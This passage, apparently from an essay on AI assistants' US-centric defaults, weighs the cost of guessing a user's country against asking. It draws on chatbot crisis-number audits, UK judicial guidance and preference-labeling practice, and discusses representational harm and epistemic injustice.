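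(⅓ × 0.9) / (⅓ × 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.6) ≈ 0.43

This effect partly reinforces itself. If people abroad learn from a US default to name their country, Americans will make up a larger share of those who still leave it out, and the default will look more accurate than it did at first.

No developer appears to publish the share this argument depends on. Under these assumptions, a share from a third to somewhat more than half seems plausible for a general assistant. It could be far higher for a service that sells mainly to American companies.

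### When a guess costs less than a question

Let e be the chance that the American answer is wrong for the user, L the cost of a wrong answer, Q the cost of asking and S the cost of covering several locales. Assuming the United States has an expected cost of e × L. It makes sense only if

e × L < the smaller of Q and S

The table applies this rule to three requests, using invented figures for the seconds of a user's time lost. It assumes that the American answer is wrong for everyone outside the United States, so e is 1 minus the US share.

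| | Spelling in a short text | Oven temperature | Employment law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong guess | 5 | 60 | 7,200 |
| Cost of asking | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of covering several locales | 10 | 2 | 60 |
| Expected cost of assuming the US, if 20% of users are American | 4 | 48 | 5,760 |
| If a third are | 3.3 | 40 | 4,800 |
| If 60% are | 2 | 24 | 2,880 |
| If 90% are | 0.5 | 6 | 720 |
| US share above which the guess is cheaper | Any | 97% | 99.7% |

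For spelling, a wrong guess inconveniences users less than any way of avoiding it, so the assistant should just pick one, but this doesn't determine which. Even if no user were American, asking about "color" would waste time, and the sensible choice would be "colour". To be justified, the US default must therefore also inconvenience users less on average than some other default.

The best answer to a question about oven temperature gives both units, as in "180 °C (350 °F)". Reading a second number takes almost no time, while converting one takes a minute, so giving Fahrenheit alone makes sense only if at least about 97% of users are American.

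Assuming that the user is American does the most harm in employment law, because some people will act on a wrong answer. Employers in most American states can dismiss workers without giving a reason, while many other countries require one. Suppose 90% of users abroad notice that an answer is about the United States and lose 30 seconds, while 10% don't notice and lose the equivalent of 20 hours' work, perhaps because they drop a valid claim. The average loss is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 72,000 seconds, or about two hours. The assistant should therefore ask which country the user is in unless nearly everyone who sends such prompts is American.

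So for two of these three requests, it hardly matters whether the US share is 20% or 60%. The share matters most when a wrong guess is only a little worse than the alternative. If a wrong guess wasted 40 seconds and asking a question took 20, assuming the US would become the better choice once the US share passed 50%.

The numbers are rough, but the conclusion for employment law doesn't depend on their precision. If a wrong answer did a tenth as much harm, the necessary US share would still be about 97%. Asking can also fail, because the model may still get the local rule wrong. If asking prevented only half of the mistakes, the necessary share would fall from 99.7% to 99.4%.

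A labeler that followed this rule would have no reason to prefer "color" to "colour" when two answers are otherwise equal. It would favor the oven answer with both units and the clarifying question about dismissal. The rule is a standard for judging labels and doesn't show how current labelers behave.

### The likeliest country can still be the wrong guess

In *Search Arena*, the United States had nearly twice as many users as the next country. It was therefore the best single guess about an unknown user's country, but that guess would have been wrong for the 81% of users who lived elsewhere. The guess would do better for English prompts, but if a third of the users writing them lived in the United States, it would still be wrong for the other two thirds.

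The country a user is most likely to live in also may not use the convention most likely to suit them. Suppose 33 of 100 people who ask about an oven live in the United States, and 60 of the other 67 have ovens marked in Celsius. The United States is still the most common country by a wide margin, but a Celsius answer suits 60 people and a Fahrenheit answer only 40.

The tax year ends on December 31 in Germany as well as in the United States, so that answer is also right for some people elsewhere, even if the assistant chose it with Americans in mind. India's tax year ends on March 31 and Britain's on April 5, and neither date would be right in as many countries. "December 31" could therefore be a good guess even if the assistant assumed no particular country. But the rest of the answer would still be wrong for a German reader if it said to write to the IRS.

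A developer who wants a default should choose one for each convention separately, based on how many people it suits. An assistant could reasonably combine American spelling with Celsius, though that combination would match no particular country.

### Crisis numbers and court papers

Audits show that models give answers for the wrong country, but not whether those answers reach people who might act on them. Some evidence from two areas is closer to real use.

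Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland tested mental-health chatbots with messages that suggested a growing risk of suicide. Of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care, 18 at first gave numbers for services in a different country, according to Scienceline. Wojciech Pichowicz, one of the researchers, says in the university's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* that most of the chatbots gave American numbers. After the testers entered a location, only slightly more than half of the chatbots could give the right number.

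The tests used scripted messages, and many of the apps are much less capable than a leading assistant. The results still show a limit of clarifying questions, since an app can be told the country and still fail to use it. A question is also a poor first response in an emergency, when 20 seconds may matter and the user may not reply. A short list of phone numbers labeled by country, or a single number chosen from the user's location, would be safer.

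The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) tells judges in England and Wales that chatbots often draw heavily on US law. Its signs that AI may have written a document include American spelling, overseas cases and unfamiliar citations, sometimes from the United States. It adds that a chatbot may be the only source of advice for some people without a lawyer, who can rarely check its answers.

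The guidance gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether anyone has lost a case as a result. But it does suggest that American spelling isn't always harmless. A reader probably loses about five seconds to it in a recipe, but "color" in a court document could make a judge suspect that a chatbot wrote the submission, and the judge may then ask what checks the person made.

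### What a single label leaves out

In the argument so far, the US default is a guess that an assistant can drop as soon as the user mentions Leeds. A preference label is more permanent because it includes no condition such as "if the user is American".

Suppose 60 American and 40 British raters judge answers about when the tax year ends, and each chooses the date that is correct in their own country. A developer who stores only the majority choice records a single label preferring "December 31" and loses the 40 British votes and the reason for them.

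Storing all 100 votes preserves the 60–40 split but not its cause. The Bradley–Terry formula would fit the same score gap if 100 people without firm views had each picked the American date with a probability of 60%. Everyone would then slightly prefer "December 31". In the actual case, that date is right for 60 people and wrong for 40, so the assistant needs to find out which group the user belongs to. Developers who later download the votes without the raters' countries can't distinguish these two situations, and training on either can produce almost uniformly American answers.

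When a single AI model labels the data, the British view may never be recorded, because there are no other annotators to disagree. "Omission" would then be more accurate than "erasure", since nobody deleted anything. But omission is harder to detect afterward, because if the labels always follow American defaults, they contain no disagreement to look for.

The people who know least about local rules are likely to bear most of the harm. Wang and Suresh point out that users usually have to detect and correct a wrong-country answer themselves, and that multilingual users with little knowledge of local institutions are especially exposed. In the employment example, if 99% of lifelong residents but only 70% of recent immigrants notice that the rules are American, residents lose an average of about 12 minutes and immigrants lose six hours. Wang and Suresh did not measure whether users notice, so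 the true gap is unknown.

The decision rule adds everyone's time together, which hides this difference. If 998 of 1,000 users are American, assuming the United States wastes about 14,400 seconds of the other two users' time in total, while asking everyone takes 20,000. The rule therefore favors the guess, and two people lose two hours each so that the rest can save 20 seconds each. People will disagree about whether that is fair, and better estimates of where users live can't settle that disagreement.

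### Epistemic injustice and representational harm

Wang and Suresh connect their findings to work on epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In a 2007 book, Fricker described two main kinds. Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener believes someone less out of prejudice about who they are, as when a jury discounts a witness because of race. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of an important experience, partly because their group had little say in forming its concepts. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who experienced it had trouble explaining, even to themselves, what was wrong.

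Testimonial injustice fits some labeling practices but not the US default in general. If a developer checks raters against the majority and dismisses a rater in Leeds as careless for choosing "5 April", the developer is treating the rater's knowledge as a mistake. This comes close to Fricker's idea, and it would fit fully if the developer doubted the rater because of prejudice against British or Nigerian workers. Being outvoted is not enough. Nor is a developer's decision to save money with an AI labeler, because a developer who never asks the person in Leeds has no answer to disbelieve.

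Hermeneutical injustice fits less well, because British people have a clear concept of their tax year, and so does anyone who looks it up. The data format loosely resembles this kind of injustice, since a rater who must choose A or B can't record "right in Leeds, wrong in Ohio". But the form only lacks a field, which a developer could add in an afternoon.

Representational harm is a better match. Researchers who study AI bias use this term for harm from how a system portrays a group, including a failure to acknowledge that the group exists. They contrast it with allocative harm, in which a system denies people money, work or another benefit. An assistant that states "The tax year ends on December 31" as a universal fact speaks as if people with other tax years didn't exist. One such answer is trivial, so the argument that this is harmful depends on similar answers recurring across many subjects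 and users.

"Erasure" describes some of these cases better than others. Using the spelling "color" doesn't deny that British people exist, just as a London newspaper doesn't deny that Americans exist by printing "colour". The concern is also stronger for countries that English-language media already tend to ignore than for Britain, which they cover constantly. And the term doesn't capture the practical loss to a worker who drops a valid claim because the answer assumed they were in the United States. That loss would be just as bad if the assistant had mentioned the worker's country but given the wrong answer for it.

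### Visible defaults and British replacements

Much of the objection concerns defaults that users can't see. Opening an answer with "In the United States" keeps the same default but makes it much easier to catch. If that phrase raised the share of users abroad who notice the mismatch from 90% to 99%, the average time lost to a wrong employment answer would fall from about two hours to 12 minutes. With a US share of one third, the expected loss per user would drop from 4,800 seconds to about 500. Asking which country the user means would still take only 20 seconds.

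A default that users can change is better still. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* describes an app called Ash that sends users to an outside directory of crisis services, where they pick a country and see at least three hotlines. Another app, Wysa, correctly matched its crisis numbers to the user's location. A directory can go offline and location data can be wrong, but users of the directory can at least see which country they have chosen.

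Visibility helps users without repairing the labels, since a labeler can still favor the American answer when both answers name their country.

The objection is also much weaker for spelling than for law. Treating every American spelling, such as "color", as erasure would take effort away from the most harmful mistakes and could make people less willing to take those seriously.

Replacing American conventions with British ones would help relatively few people. India was second to the United States in Claude use with 5.8%, so Britain's share must have been smaller, and an assistant that assumed British law would be wrong for more than 94% of use.

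Small countries have the same problem in other languages. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that answers in Spanish under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador and over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States. Even if every American answer were removed, a Honduran user would still get Mexican ones.

### Erasure from answers and erasure from the label record

"Erasure" can refer to what the assistant writes or to what the data preserve. In answers, it means a foreign rule replaces the local one, as in 6.5% of the non-English replies in LocQA. Mor-Lan and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the model has learned the local fact.

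Erasure in the label record means that the data no longer show who preferred which answer, or that anyone disagreed. This can happen without affecting the assistant's answers. An assistant with access to the user's location might give the right tax date in Leeds even if every label in its training data favors "December 31". Conversely, a developer could store each rater's country and still release an assistant that has no access to its users' locations and so defaults to American answers.

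An assistant's answers and the preference data behind them need separate checks. Audits like LocQA cover the answers. To check the data, researchers have to see whether the dataset includes individual votes, the raters' countries and an option such as "depends on where the user lives". A dataset with none of these can't show whether users elsewhere would have disagreed, however well the finished assistant performs.

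An American answer is also easier to correct than a set of missing votes. A user who spots the answer can ask again, and a developer can change how an assistant responds without collecting new labels. To restore missing votes, a developer who has published only winners and losers would have to go back to the original raters, if there were any, or recruit new ones. By then, other developers may already have trained on the published pairs. Storing a country code with each human vote takes almost no effort at the time, although it reveals something about the rater. For an AI labeler, the developer can store the country it was instructed to assume, or record that the instructions named none.
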